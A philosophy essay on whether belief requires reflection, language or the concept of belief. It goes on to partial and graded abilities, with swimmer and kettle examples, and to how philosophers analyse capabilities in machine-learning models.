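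Davidson argued that there can be no thought at all without language, and his argument begins with an example of surprise. A man believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket, and is surprised to find nothing. According to Davidson, the man's surprise requires him to be aware of the contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now. He must therefore believe that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief.

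1. A creature can have beliefs only if it has a general stock of them.
2. A creature with such a stock must be capable of surprise about some of the things it believes.
3. To be surprised is, in part, to recognise that something one believed was false.
4. Recognising this requires the concept of belief.
5. So a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.

Davidson added that only creatures that communicate in language can have this concept. *Donald Davidson*, a page of teaching notes by a Dr. Murphy, explains why with a story about two monkeys that climb a tree whenever they see a lion. One day, in poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle, and the other sees it react wrongly. A lone monkey could make the same error and suffer for it, but Davidson thought it could never realise its mistake. Murphy finds this part of Davidson's article too compressed,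 and the story doesn't explain why a lone monkey could not learn about mistakes from their consequences.

The main weakness of the argument is that "surprise" can mean two things. A dog that digs for its bone and finds nothing may stop, sniff around and try another spot. It has detected a mismatch between what it remembered and what it found. If that counts as surprise, premise 3 is false, because the dog's memory and discovery are about the bone, not about a belief. If surprise requires the thought "I was wrong", premise 3 is true, but premise 2 needs a defence, because it isn't obvious why a creature with many beliefs must be able to think this about any of them.

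A defender could say that without this thought there are only responses that work or fail. Murphy's example is a male wasp that tries to mate with an orchid shaped like a female wasp. We could call this a mistake only if the wasp was trying to produce offspring rather than just to copulate, and for the wasp there is no such distinction. A man in a similar situation could have a false belief about what he was doing. The argument is convincing about the wasp but less so about the dog, which is plainly looking for a bone and changes its search when it doesn't find one.

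Adina Roskies, in *Davidson's Master Argument*, identifies a weaker requirement in Davidson's writings, that a believer must have a concept of objective truth, which would not require a rich understanding of what beliefs are. A reply, *Roskies' reconstruction of Davidson*, suggests that rational agents may need the concept of belief to reflect and to justify what they do, but not to have beliefs.

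The original requirement has a consequence that is hard to accept. If most three-year-olds fail false-belief tests because they lack the concept of belief, then a three-year-old who points to the box and says the marble is in there doesn't believe that it is. Davidson could reply that she has part of the concept, but his argument would then give her only part of what belief requires, and he thought we had no adequate way to describe such a state. He also declined to say whether dolphins, apes or human embryos are rational, or whether computers fail to be rational only because of how they came into existence.

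### Whether to believe it and whether it is true

When a president announces that another country is hiding weapons, a listener may ask herself whether to believe him. She can answer only by asking whether the country is hiding weapons, not whether the belief would comfort her or please her friends. Shah and Velleman call this transparency and point out that supposing and imagining lack it. A person who is sure the country has no weapons can still suppose, for the sake of argument, that it does.

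They use transparency to argue for a claim about the concept of belief.

1. Someone deliberating about whether to believe something can settle the matter only by considering whether it is true.
2. The tendency of beliefs to follow the evidence can't explain this.
3. The best explanation is that the concept of belief includes a standard, by which a belief is correct if and only if it is true.

They support the second premise by pointing out that wishful thinking sometimes affects what people believe. If belief had to follow the evidence strictly, wishful beliefs would be impossible. If it had to follow the evidence only loosely, someone deliberating about what to believe could openly give her wishes a little weight, and she can't. A standard of correctness avoids the problem because it guides people only when they are thinking of an attitude as a belief. Wishes can still influence them at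 other times, or without their noticing.

Benjamin Wald denies that Shah and Velleman's account explains transparency. On his reading, they argue that because believing for reasons other than evidence would be irrational, it is impossible. His worry is reasonable, since people do many other things they know to be irrational.

Shah and Velleman deny that a creature must be able to ask itself whether to believe something in order to have beliefs. They argue that a person who deliberates must already believe that her methods of finding out tend to lead to the truth, so nobody can form her first beliefs by deliberating. That argument alone doesn't rule out a child acquiring her first beliefs and the ability to deliberate together. But Shah and Velleman also say explicitly that toddlers and animals have beliefs, and are "believers unwittingly" because they can't think of their beliefs as beliefs.

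Shah and Velleman's account also produces a new kind of borderline case. A philosopher has long regarded a colleague as an adversary, and this opinion has survived some opportunities to disprove it. It could be a belief or a fantasy that spurs her to work harder. On their view, no fact settles which it is, and she has to decide whether to hold the opinion to the standard of truth. She has all the capacities that belief requires, so indeterminacy about belief doesn't always come from partial mastery.

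### Answering for what one believes

The philosopher Matthew Boyle starts from what we expect of adults. If a political analyst thinks there will soon be a war, we expect her to know that she thinks so and to be able to tell us why. We also hold her responsible for her opinion. Boyle contrasts this with responsibility for a bicycle, which she can look after and repair but which is not her own activity.

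1. A mature human believer can normally say what she believes and why, without studying herself as an observer would.
2. She can do this because her belief is her present answer to a question, which she holds for reasons.
3. So for such a believer, the ability to answer for a belief is part of what it is to believe, and not an extra ability to inspect something stored in her mind.

Roessler, in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, illustrates the first premise with an analyst who reports her belief oddly. She says that her judgments usually express what she believes, that she has just judged that there will be a war, and that this is good evidence that she believes it. Faced with a report like this, Boyle would want "to speak to the believer herself", not to her biographer.

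The conclusion is about mature human beings, so it doesn't rule out that others have beliefs. In his 2024 book, *Transparency and Reflection*, Boyle also allows that someone could deliberate competently without having the concept of belief. She could ask "Is it going to rain?", look at the clouds and reach a conclusion without thinking about herself. She could weigh reasons and settle questions, but she couldn't know what she believes.

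Roessler argues that a good deliberator must be able to think about her own knowledge. Suppose the evidence for and against rain is evenly balanced. She should withhold judgment, and to do so for the right reason she has to think "I don't know whether it will rain". It would be wrong for her to think that there is no evidence, because there is plenty on both sides, or that the question has no answer.

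Someone who can explain why she is withholding judgment is thinking about her own ignorance, but a creature may be able to respond to its ignorance without thinking about it. In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton reported an experiment in which rhesus monkeys could decline a memory test and take a less attractive reward. They did better on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they had no chance to decline. Something about the state of their memory was guiding their choice, but the result doesn't show that they were thinking about what they knew.

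### How much reflection adds

In *On Reflection* (2012), Hilary Kornblith argues that philosophers expect too much of reflection. They often say that we need to reflect because our unreflective beliefs may be unreliable, but reflection relies on other beliefs and further reasoning, which may be unreliable too. If a belief were acceptable only after we had checked it, we would never finish checking, because each check would rely on further beliefs that also needed checking.

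Kornblith also draws on a 1977 psychology study in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about quality, and nearly all of them denied that the position had made any difference. Kornblith concludes that reflection often makes people more confident in their beliefs without making the beliefs more accurate. He sees reflection as one more process that produces beliefs, and he thinks creatures that never reflect can have beliefs and even knowledge.

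These arguments work well against the view that reflection is what makes a belief trustworthy. They are weaker against Boyle, who doesn't claim that people are good at explaining themselves. The shopper is still answerable for her opinion, since she ought to give it up once someone shows her that the four pairs are the same. But the experiment raises doubts about Boyle's second premise, because if the quality of the stockings didn't lead to her opinion, it is unclear in what sense she holds it for that reason.

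The other common objection is that a requirement to deliberate would deny beliefs to young children and animals. Tyler Burge argues that they have beliefs based on perception, though they lack the concepts they would need to give reasons for these beliefs, such as the concept of normal conditions. The objection applies directly to Davidson's argument, but Shah and Velleman, Frankish, and Boyle all agree with Burge that these creatures have beliefs. Frankish and Boyle also try to explain why deliberation seems so important to belief in adults.

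### Two levels of belief

In *Mind and Supermind* (2004), Keith Frankish argues that the everyday word "belief" covers two kinds of state. Basic beliefs are non-conscious, come in degrees of confidence, form without a decision, and don't need language. A driver who slows down before a familiar bend relies on basic beliefs about the road. Superbeliefs are conscious commitments to use a proposition as a premise in one's reasoning. If the driver reads engineers' reports, concludes that a bridge on her route is unsafe, and plans her journeys accordingly, she has a superbelief about the bridge.

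Not every such commitment is a belief. A lawyer may take her client's innocence as a premise in court while privately thinking him guilty. Frankish counts a premise as a superbelief only if the person is also prepared to use it when the truth is what matters. He thinks superbeliefs depend on basic beliefs and desires, because the driver keeps to her commitment only if, at the basic level, she wants to keep it and believes she has made it. A creature can therefore have basic beliefs without superbeliefs, but not the reverse.

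On this view, a dog can fully have basic beliefs without having any superbeliefs. A seven-year-old may be an in-between case for superbeliefs only, if she can adopt a premise but tends to lose track of it halfway through a long piece of reasoning. The view explains why both sides of the dispute seem partly right, since deliberation is necessary for one kind of belief but not the other. One objection is that superbeliefs are really a kind of policy. People can adopt policies for convenience, whereas Shah and Velleman argue that nobody can simply choose to believe something. Frankish tries to meet this objection by counting only premises used in reasoning that aims at truth. The restriction is plausible in the case of the driver, who would not have adopted her premise if the reports had cleared the bridge.

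### Reason as a way of having a mind

Frankish's theory seems to be additive in the sense Boyle (2012) defines in *Additive Theories of Rationality*. An additive theory first explains perception and desire without mentioning reasons, and then adds the capacity for rational thought. Boyle's *Essentially Rational Animals* defends the older idea, which he finds in Aristotle and Aquinas, that reason transforms the whole mind. On this view, reason is the distinctive way in which a rational animal has all its powers, rather than one more power alongside sight and memory.

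Boyle explains this by comparing plants with animals. The roots of a tree may grow around a stone, but the tree isn't trying to get around it. It grows as its kind grows, and the stone is in the way. But a cat chases one particular mouse, and if it catches a different one, it has missed the one it was after. The tree and the cat both literally do things, but doing something is different for an animal. Boyle thinks reason makes a similar difference, because someone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing and why.

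Boyle replies that Burge's argument works only if "belief" has a single definition that applies in exactly the same way to animals and adult humans. He denies that it does, and treats animal belief and rational belief as two species of one genus. Both are really beliefs, but only rational belief involves being answerable for reasons.

Boyle's view also distinguishes immature rationality from partial rationality. A man can become a father, but he never became a human being, since he didn't exist before he was one. Jerry Fodor objected that the gap between animal minds and ours can't be unbridgeable, because our babies turn into us. On Boyle's view, a baby is a rational animal from the beginning, although her capacities have yet to develop, so she never changes from one kind of mind to another.

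A newborn kitten with its eyes closed and an adult mole both see almost nothing, but the kitten is an immature member of a species that sees well, whereas the mole sees about as well as moles do. Similarly, a toddler and a chimpanzee may both be able to revise what they expect without being able to state a reason for it, but only the toddler is at an early stage of developing the ability to give reasons. The comparison also helps in understanding the case of Mrs T, whose failing memory was an impairment and not just a smaller set of abilities.

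However, the kitten still can't see, even though it belongs to a species that can. Similarly, we can infer what the toddler will probably learn to do, and what would count as a problem in her development, from the kind of animal she is, but we can't infer what she believes today. To conclude that she already has rational beliefs, we would need to show that some of her present states play that role, perhaps because adults already ask her for reasons and she is beginning to respond.

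*Transformative Theories of Rationality*, an abstract about perception, also criticizes the transformative view. It argues that if non-rational animals don't perceive in precisely the sense in which we do, they don't perceive at all. An analogous argument about belief would count against Boyle's two species. Boyle could answer that plants and animals both grow and act, but in different ways. Critics can fairly ask him to show that the same is true of perception or belief. It is also unclear which animals count as rational. Hegarty (2025), in *Practically Rational Animals*, argues that animals that invent their own ways of achieving a goal, if there are any, are probably self-conscious. Boyle takes no position on how to classify particular animal species.

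### A historian who never notices contradictions

Nora is a historian who dates old letters. She weighs the evidence on any single question very well, and she gives up a date when better evidence comes in. On Monday she concludes from a letter's paper and postmark that a composer spent all of March 1791 in Vienna. On Tuesday she concludes from a diary and a passenger list that he spent that whole month in Naples. She keeps using both conclusions and never notices that they conflict, even when her notes are side by side on the desk.

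Davidson's verdict on Nora should depend on the extent of her inability to notice contradictions. If she can look back at a date she no longer accepts and think "I was wrong about that", she has the concept of belief, and a few unnoticed contradictions don't prevent her from being a believer. But to recognise that she was wrong, she has to notice a conflict between what she believed then and what she believes now. If she can't notice even that, she only replaces one answer with another and is never surprised in Davidson's sense. His argument would then imply that she has no beliefs, despite her skill with evidence. I think this counts against the argument, because it makes all her beliefs depend on one ability that she rarely needs in her work.

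She believes both things on Shah and Velleman's account, because each time she asked where the composer was, considered the evidence in order to get the answer right, and accepted the result. At least one of her beliefs is incorrect, but on their account she can hold both without noticing this. Kornblith would agree that she believes both. He would have good reason to doubt that more reflection would help her, since reflection is her weakness, and a colleague who reads her notes would probably help more.

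On Boyle's view, Nora owes us an answer if we ask how the composer could have been in two cities at once. If she sees the problem as soon as we ask, she is an ordinary rational believer who is bad at checking her own conclusions. If she still can't see it, she would be only partly able to answer for her beliefs. She could give her reasons for each conclusion but couldn't respond to the contradiction between them, which is one of the most basic reasons for giving one up.

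For Frankish, whether Nora believes both conclusions would depend on how she uses them. If she relies on both Vienna and Naples whenever the composer's whereabouts matter, she has two superbeliefs and manages them badly. If she uses Vienna only when working on the letter and Naples only when working on the diary, neither is a premise she is prepared to use wherever the truth matters. They would be more like the lawyer's premise about her client, except that Nora doesn't know she is restricting their use.

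On the transformative view, it also matters what kind of thing has the weakness. A child who draws good conclusions one at a time but misses contradictions between them is still developing a capacity that human beings normally have, and in Nora that capacity is impaired. A computer program that dated letters exactly as Nora does and missed the same contradictions would be neither immature nor impaired, since no fuller form of reason belongs to its kind. This is a reason to describe the three differently and to try to teach the child. But to know whether the program will still place the composer in Vienna when someone asks about Naples, we have to study how it stores and uses its conclusions, as we would with Nora.

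## What it is to have an ability in part

Someone who says that Nora can't notice contradictions might mean that she never learned to, or only that she is too tired today. In *On the Soul*, Aristotle found a similar ambiguity in the word "knower". We may call a man a knower just because human beings are capable of knowledge, even if he has never studied grammar. We may mean that he has learned grammar and can use it whenever he likes, if nothing outside him prevents it. Or we may mean that he is using it now, for instance to recognise a letter as an A.

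The untaught man and the trained grammarian both have unused potential. To realise it, the untaught man has to change through repeated instruction, whereas the grammarian only has to start using the knowledge he already has. Aristotle thought that "teaching" was the wrong word for whatever prompts the grammarian to start. He also doubted that learning is an alteration in the usual sense, in which one quality replaces its contrary, because learning develops something the learner already had potentially. Bowin, in *Aristotle on ‘First Transitions’ in De Anima II 5*, calls the change from being able to know something to knowing it a "first transition", as distinct from the change from knowing it to thinking about it.

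"Can believe" is ambiguous in the same way. A newborn can believe that Seoul is the capital of South Korea in the sense that human beings can learn such things. Her ten-year-old brother, who has never heard of Seoul, can believe it in a stronger sense, since he will as soon as somebody tells him. Their mother already believes it, and her belief is like the grammarian's knowledge because she has it even when she is asleep. Aristotle's distinction therefore applies both to the capacity to form beliefs and to each belief, which a person may or may not be using at the moment.

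A pupil halfway through a grammar book has partial mastery of the grammar, since he can already parse some sentences but not others. A newborn may later learn about Seoul, but that potential is not partial mastery of anything.

### Ability in general and ability now

A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet can still play tennis in one sense, but in another he can't, because he couldn't hit a serve now. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, explains that philosophers call the ability he keeps general and the one he lacks specific. Unfavourable temporary circumstances take away the specific ability but not the general one. They can include the condition of the person's own body, as when a cyclist breaks her leg.

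A general ability requires success across many situations. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré pointed out that a typist who says she can type sixty words a minute means that she normally manages it when she tries, not just that she once did it by a fluke.

Losing a specific ability can look like partial mastery of the general one. A man with a high fever may be unable to follow an explanation today, although his general ability to form beliefs is as good as ever. Someone with dementia may have the same trouble because the general ability is declining, so waiting for a better day will help less. A visitor can't tell which of these is happening from one bad afternoon.

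Specific abilities can also be incomplete, though philosophers disagree about this. John Maier thinks an agent either has the option of doing something in a given situation or doesn't. Jaster imagines two equally good pianists, one of whom has drunk too much coffee and is a little shaky. Both can play a difficult piece this morning, but the shaky one can't play it as well. This seems a good counterexample, at least for activities that people can do well or badly.

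### What has to be true of someone who can

According to the conditional analysis, which G. E. Moore made famous, a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried, or chose to. Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer objected that this conditional may be true of someone who is unable to try. A man with a terror of spiders would easily pick one up if he tried, but he can't bring himself to try. The conditional can also be false of someone who has the ability. The tennis player would fail if he tried to serve without a racquet, yet he has the general ability to serve.

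Some philosophers have responded by treating abilities as dispositions to succeed when one tries. A glass wrapped in padding is still fragile, and a tennis player could likewise keep his disposition without his racquet. But *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster 2017) argues that this view inherits some of the problems of the conditional analysis. *Are abilities dispositions?* (Vetter 2019) also rejects it as a general account, along with a rival account that epistemologists use.

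The simple conditional analysis has no obvious place for partial ability. On the standard theory of such conditionals, we consider the possible situations where the person tries that are most like the actual one. The conditional is true if she succeeds in all of them and false otherwise. A beginner who would succeed about half the time therefore counts as unable.

The possibility analysis errs in the other direction. It holds that someone can do something if doing it is compatible with the relevant facts about her and her surroundings. A hopeless darts player might hit the bull's-eye once in a thousand throws, so it is possible for her to hit it, but few people would say she is able to. Mandelkern (2024), in *Multi-modal and conditional views*, quotes the logician Mark Brown, who followed a suggestion of Anthony Kenny's and held that ability requires reliable success. Schwarz (2020), in *Ability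 and Possibility*, likewise traces many of the analysis's problems to its treating even an accidental success as proof of ability.

*Dynamic Modality in a Possible Worlds Framework* (2012) sets out another of Kenny's objections. If it is possible that A or B will happen, then either A is possible or B is. But someone with a face-down pack of cards is able to pick a card that is either red or black, without being able to pick a red one when asked for red or a black one when asked for black. So ability doesn't follow the same logic as possibility. This matters for tests with two answers, such as the marble experiment. A child can always name the basket or the box, and will often be right, but this doesn't show that she is able to name the right one.

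How easily something could happen comes in degrees, although mere possibility and the conditional do not. In *Dispositions without Conditionals*, Vetter proposes that a fragile vase is one that can break easily, rather than one that would break if someone struck it. Similarly, one could say that a good darts player can hit the bull's-eye easily and a poor one only with difficulty. This allows for partial ability, but "easily" needs explaining, since the hopeless player's lucky throw may have taken her no effort. If "easily" means that she would hit the bull's-eye in many of the situations that could arise, the account is close to Jaster's, which counts successes.

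Jaster holds that a person has an ability if she succeeds in a large enough proportion of the relevant possible situations. For intentional actions, these are the situations in which she intends to perform the action. How large a proportion is enough depends on why we are asking, so the same degree of ability can be enough in one conversation and too little in another. A very bad driver can truthfully say "yes, I can drive" when a car needs moving across an empty car park, and "no" when it needs taking through a crowded city.

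On this view, ability has two dimensions. One is proportion, which Jaster calls reliability, and the other is the quality of the performance, which she calls achievement. A weather forecaster might be roughly right every day, while her colleague is exactly right on most days and badly wrong on the rest. Which of them is better depends on what the forecast is for.

Several philosophers think that counting successes misses something important. Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, argues that no plausible version of the method correctly measures how liable an ability is to fail. Mayr and Vetter, in *Adaptive abilities*, object that existing accounts neglect how people adapt while using an ability. Suppose two waiters have spilled equally few drinks, one because he adjusts when someone bumps into him and the other because nobody ever does. Only the first would cope with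 a crowd. Someone who measures ability by the proportion of successes can reply that the relevant situations include crowded ones, where the second waiter would spill more. That reply works for this example, but it makes the result depend mostly on which situations are counted.

Failures can also reveal ability. In *Failure and Success in Agency*, Heering rejects the view that people exercise an ability only when they succeed, because they can also be exercising one when they spill water, misremember lines or mess up songs. An actor who gets one line of a long speech wrong makes a mistake that someone who never learned the speech could not make. Similarly, a child who draws a wrong conclusion from what she has learned may still be exercising an ability to reason about it.

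### Two swimmers with the same score

Petra and Lucas are learning to swim across a small bay. Petra always gets across in calm water and never in waves. Lucas gets across half the time in either condition, and nobody can tell beforehand which attempts will succeed. If half the days are calm, each succeeds on half of all days.

| | Calm days | Days with waves | Overall, half of days calm | Overall, nine in ten days calm |
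|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | 100% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Lucas | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Petra's overall success rate is w × c + (1 − w) × r, where w is the share of calm days, c is her success rate in calm water and r is her success rate in waves. The overall rate therefore depends on how often the bay is calm as well as on how well she does in each condition. Any measure of ability that uses a single proportion has this problem, because someone has to decide how much each kind of situation counts.

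Petra's ability has a narrow range, meaning that it works in few kinds of situation, but it is perfectly reliable within that range. Lucas's ability extends to both kinds of water and is unreliable in each. Jaster uses "reliability" to cover both range and how often a person succeeds within it. She takes from Ruth Millikan the example of a driver who extends her range by learning to drive safely on ice. She adds that a person also becomes more reliable by succeeding more often in circumstances she could already sometimes manage. Jaster can treat the two alike because both increase the proportion of successes, but distinguishing them helps in predicting or teaching a learner.

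If we record a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and half the days are calm, both swimmers' results have a variance of 0.25. All of Petra's variance comes from the difference between calm and rough days, so we can predict exactly what she will do from the weather forecast. Lucas's variance is all between days of the same kind, so the forecast doesn't help us predict his results. A lifeguard could safely let Petra swim alone on a calm day, but never Lucas. An instructor should take Petra into gentle waves, whereas Lucas needs a more consistent stroke before the sea makes any difference.

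Lucas's failures may only seem random. An instructor who watches him closely might notice that he gets across whenever he breathes out under water and fails whenever he holds his breath. Described that way, he is like Petra, reliable within a narrow range. So whether an ability falls short in range or in reliability depends on how finely we sort the situations. The distinction is still useful. If finer sorting makes the failures predictable, the instructor knows what to change. If no sorting helps, she should expect more failures wherever he swims.

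### Range and reliability in a single belief

The same two measures apply to a person's dispositions towards one proposition. Edith and Walter have memory problems, and each has a son who has told them that the kettle is broken. Edith always says it's broken when her son asks, but always fills it when she wants tea. Walter gives the right answer about half the times he is asked, and leaves the kettle alone about half the times he wants tea. If the sons give answers and tea-making equal weight, both parents respond as a believer would about half the time.

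Edith's range is narrow, because the information affects what she says but not what she does. A note on the kettle would help. She resembles Schwitzgebel's Ellen, who assents to a rule about Spanish nouns but doesn't follow it when she speaks. Walter's range is wider, but his responses within it are unreliable. He is more like the children who, for months, passed some false-belief trials and failed others.

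Walter's average doesn't fully describe his state. Suppose that on each of twenty mornings his son asks about the kettle and then offers him tea. Walter might get both his answer and his response to the offer right on ten mornings and both wrong on the other ten. Then he seems to have an ordinary belief that comes and goes, and on any particular morning it isn't partial. Or his answers might be unrelated to how he responds to the offer. He would then get both right on about five mornings, both wrong on about five, and only one right on the remaining ten. On those ten mornings his dispositions conflict, and it is hard to say simply that he believes the kettle is broken or that he doesn't.

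None of this measures Walter's confidence. The sons also need to set aside excused failures before they count anything. One example is when Edith fills the broken kettle because she mistakes it for an identical one that works.

### When a machine-learning model has a capability

People who test artificial systems face the same difficulty with scores. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that when testers don't say what they mean by a capability, it is unclear what a higher score shows. Harding and Sharadin give the most detailed philosophical answer in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, where they adapt the conditional analysis to large language models.

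They start with an example in which a man called Kevin is asked to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may get one vase right by luck, or wrong because the light is bad. Even a perfect score on a large collection might not show that he can detect forgeries. He may have seen those vases before with their labels, or he may be sorting them by wear in a collection where the worn ones happen to be the forgeries.

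Language models succeed by coincidence too. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 plus 34, the right answer is no evidence that it can add. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from premises, but in 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues showed that three crude rules could explain much of its success. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When the researchers wrote examples for which these rules gave wrong answers, BERT did much worse.

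Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition to reliable success. On their analysis, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is "best explained by its being directed at" that task. These conditions include the wording of the request and the method for choosing each word of the output. Harding and Sharadin call this directedness "trying" for convenience, without claiming that models have intentions or a will.

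They test whether a model is trying by changing the input in two ways. If a model is adding 23 and 34, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but replacing "what is 23 + 34" with "what is the sum of 23 and 34" should not. The model that always answers 57 fails the first half of the test. An evaluator should generate many questions under several sets of background conditions, discard the outputs that don't count as attempts, and measure how often the rest are correct. The result is less reliable if few outputs remain.

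Developers often train models further on people's judgments of their outputs, partly to stop them from producing things like hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think this training mostly leaves the capability alone and makes the model less likely to try, because clever prompts or a little more training can bring the behaviour back. If a filter blocks every harmful output, the system made up of model and filter can't produce hate speech, but the model keeps the general capability, as the tennis player without a racquet does.

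#### What counts as trying

A harder case is a model trained so effectively that nothing could ever get it to try. Harding and Sharadin say that we would then want to call the capability gone, although it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. The man who can't bring himself to touch a spider raises the same problem. They mention a possible fix, which Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues developed for people. On this version, someone can do a thing if she could readily try something else that would lead her to do it. This also covers a woman who can dance but flails when she tries to, since she might dance well by trying to follow the music.

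In practice, testers rarely know whether a model lacks a capability or just isn't using it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists how to distinguish these two failures as an open question. The test with changed inputs helps, but Harding and Sharadin admit it has limits. In translation, almost any change to the text changes the task, so there may be no irrelevant change to make. The test also can't distinguish two processes that would behave identically in every situation, and Harding and Sharadin suggest that researchers may have to look at a model's internals.

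The test may also misclassify partial mastery. A model might add correctly when the numbers are in digits but make mistakes when they are in words. Its answer to "23 + 34" changes when the tester rewrites the question as "twenty-three plus thirty-four", so by the test it wasn't trying to add. But it may be adding, but only for some ways of writing the numbers. A model that gives varying answers to the same question is likely to fail for a similar reason. Harding and Sharadin could reply that the best explanation of the output is still that the model is adding but has trouble reading number words. This seems right, but the tester then needs more evidence than the two kinds of change provide.

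Their analysis also implies that Petra can swim across the bay and Lucas can't, because she reliably succeeds when she tries in calm water, and there are no conditions in which he does. But if the task is to cross the bay in any weather, then waves are part of the task and Petra can't do it either. So whether a learner with a narrow range is judged to have an ability depends on what the tester treats as part of the task and what as a background condition.

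More recent technical work measures shortfalls in range and reliability separately. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) groups test questions that have similar conditions and looks for consistent behaviour within each group, which helps to reveal a model's range. It warns against diagnosing a weakness from one failure, since ambiguous wording might have caused the failure. For reliability, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a model's probability of solving a particular problem. It distinguishes problems the model has virtually no chance of solving from those it solves with at least a chosen probability, and leaves an unstable region in between, where Lucas would be on every kind of day.

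### Believing is not something one tries to do

Kevin can try to spot a forgery, but he can't simply try to believe that a vase is Ming. He can try to make himself believe it, perhaps by reading only the dealer's catalogue, but then he is trying to do something else that might cause the belief. So if having an ability means succeeding when one tries, there seems to be no ability to believe, and so no one could have it in part.

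The objection is right about believing but wrong about abilities. Jaster points out that people can smell, digest food and recognise a familiar face in a crowd without trying to. Most adults can also read street signs unintentionally, which by definition they can't do on purpose. These abilities can be partial too. A man who is losing his hearing may hear low voices but miss high ones, and we measure his hearing by what he hears when there are sounds, whether or not he is listening for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on abilities reserves the word "ability" for powers connected with action, and compares this with Thomas Reid's distinction between powers that involve the will and those that don't. On that usage hearing is a power and not an ability, but it can still be limited in range or reliability.

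A belief is also distinct from the capacities that form and maintain it. Amina's belief that the library closes at five is a state, and she was in that state while she slept. She formed the belief by listening to the librarian, and she keeps it partly because she remembers. People can try to listen, remember or check a notice, and they can do all of these badly. They usually do other things that contribute to belief, such as understanding a sentence in their own language, without trying.

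A weakness in one of these capacities need not make the resulting belief partial. A woman with poor eyesight may often fail to recognise visitors, but when she recognises her brother, she fully believes that he is at the door. The man with amnesia from the previous section may fully believe his conclusion for the few minutes he remembers it. Problems with perception and memory can make people's beliefs fewer, shorter-lived or more often false, but each is still an ordinary belief.

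Capacities for using information are different. If Amina couldn't work out from the closing time that she should go before five, a dispositionalist would say that she lacked part of the belief itself, and even a representationalist might doubt that she had it. So the argument from incomplete capacity is stronger when the missing capacity is inference than when it is eyesight.

Even a complete ability to use information is not enough for belief, if Schwitzgebel is right that believing involves a tendency. Harding and Sharadin look for some background conditions in which a model reliably succeeds, which makes sense for finding out what it can do. Suppose Edith's kettle is broken, and she always puts it down if her son asks what is wrong with it just before she fills it. She is able to act on the information, because she reliably does so when asked. But to find out whether she believes that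 the kettle is broken, her son has to watch what she does when nobody asks.

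## Gradual learning of skills as a model for belief

Nobody finds it puzzling that a child in her second year of lessons can half play the piano, but it sounds much odder to say that she half believes something. If people come to believe things in the way they learn skills, the child with the hollow Earth may be no more mysterious than a piano pupil. But Ryle, who described the skater on thin ice, thought that learning a fact, unlike learning a skill, does not happen by degrees.

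### Part-trained and part-informed

Ryle pointed out in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that a boy has partial knowledge of the counties of England if he knows some but not others. But he can't partly know that Sussex is an English county: "Either he knows this fact or he does not know it." Skills, by contrast, come in degrees. An ordinary chess player knows the game fairly well, a champion knows it better, and even the champion has more to learn.

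We also acquire the two kinds of knowledge differently. Someone can tell the boy about Sussex in a moment, and it makes sense to ask when he found out. A chess teacher has to set many problems, each one that the pupil has not yet solved but is no longer quite unable to solve. Nobody asks at what moment the pupil acquired the skill, and Ryle remarked that "part-trained" means something while "part-informed" does not.

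Ryle's contrast is about knowledge, so it doesn't show that belief is all or nothing, and his own account of the skater allows for partial belief. Still, "he partly believes that Sussex is a county" sounds about as odd as "he partly knows it", so someone who thinks belief is all or nothing can use the Sussex example too.

Four years earlier, Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, had connected the two kinds of knowledge more closely. In a passage that The Information Philosopher quotes, he distinguished between having a fact the way a museum has an exhibit and having it the way a workshop has a tool. A silly person can be full of information and never know how to use it to answer a particular question. To possess a fact effectively, one has to know how to use it, which is a skill. So a boy might simply know that Sussex is a county but be only partly able to use that fact.

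### Knowing part of an answer

Many philosophers have used Ryle's contrast to argue against intellectualism, the view that knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge. They argue that if skill comes in degrees and factual knowledge doesn't, the two can't be the same. Pavese (2017) replies in *Know-How and Gradability* that people can have partial knowledge of things other than skills, such as where to find good groceries or who came to a party.

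In her main example, Gianni knows one recipe for tagliatelle al ragù. He teaches John how to knead the pasta but not how to make the sauce. John then knows in part how to make the dish. Pavese says that he knows part of a single answer to the question of how to make it. His knowledge differs from that of the boy who knows some counties and not others, because John doesn't know any complete recipe.

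She defines an answer as a pair of a question and a proposition that completely settles it. In the simplest cases, the question offers a set of possible answers that exclude one another. A true proposition is a proper part of the right answer if it rules out some of the possible answers but leaves more than one open. Suppose a university department has moved and a visitor asks for its new address. If the visitor learns only the street number, that rules out many addresses but leaves others open, so it is part of the answer. But if the visitor asks whether the department has moved to 106 Somerset Street, there are only two possible answers, and anything that rules out one of them settles the question.

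This explains why it is odd to say that someone partly knows that Sussex is a county, since whether it is a county is also a yes-or-no question. The difference Ryle noticed would then be between questions with parts and questions without them, rather than between skills and facts.

One person can also know how to do something better than another without knowing more ways to do it. The baseball pitcher Mariano Rivera used essentially one pitch, a cut fastball, yet he knew how to finish a game better than anyone. According to Pavese, he knew a better answer to the question of how to finish a game. An answer can be better because it is more precise, describes a better method, or leads to success more reliably. The answer must also be practical. Someone who watches Michael Phelps and learns that his stroke is a way to swim may still sink. A swimmer must represent the stroke in terms of movements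 she can already make, much as a computer program breaks a task into operations the machine can carry out directly.

On this account, John knows each part of the answer either completely or not at all. Pavese concludes that know-how itself "may well be nongradable", even though people often know in part how to do something.

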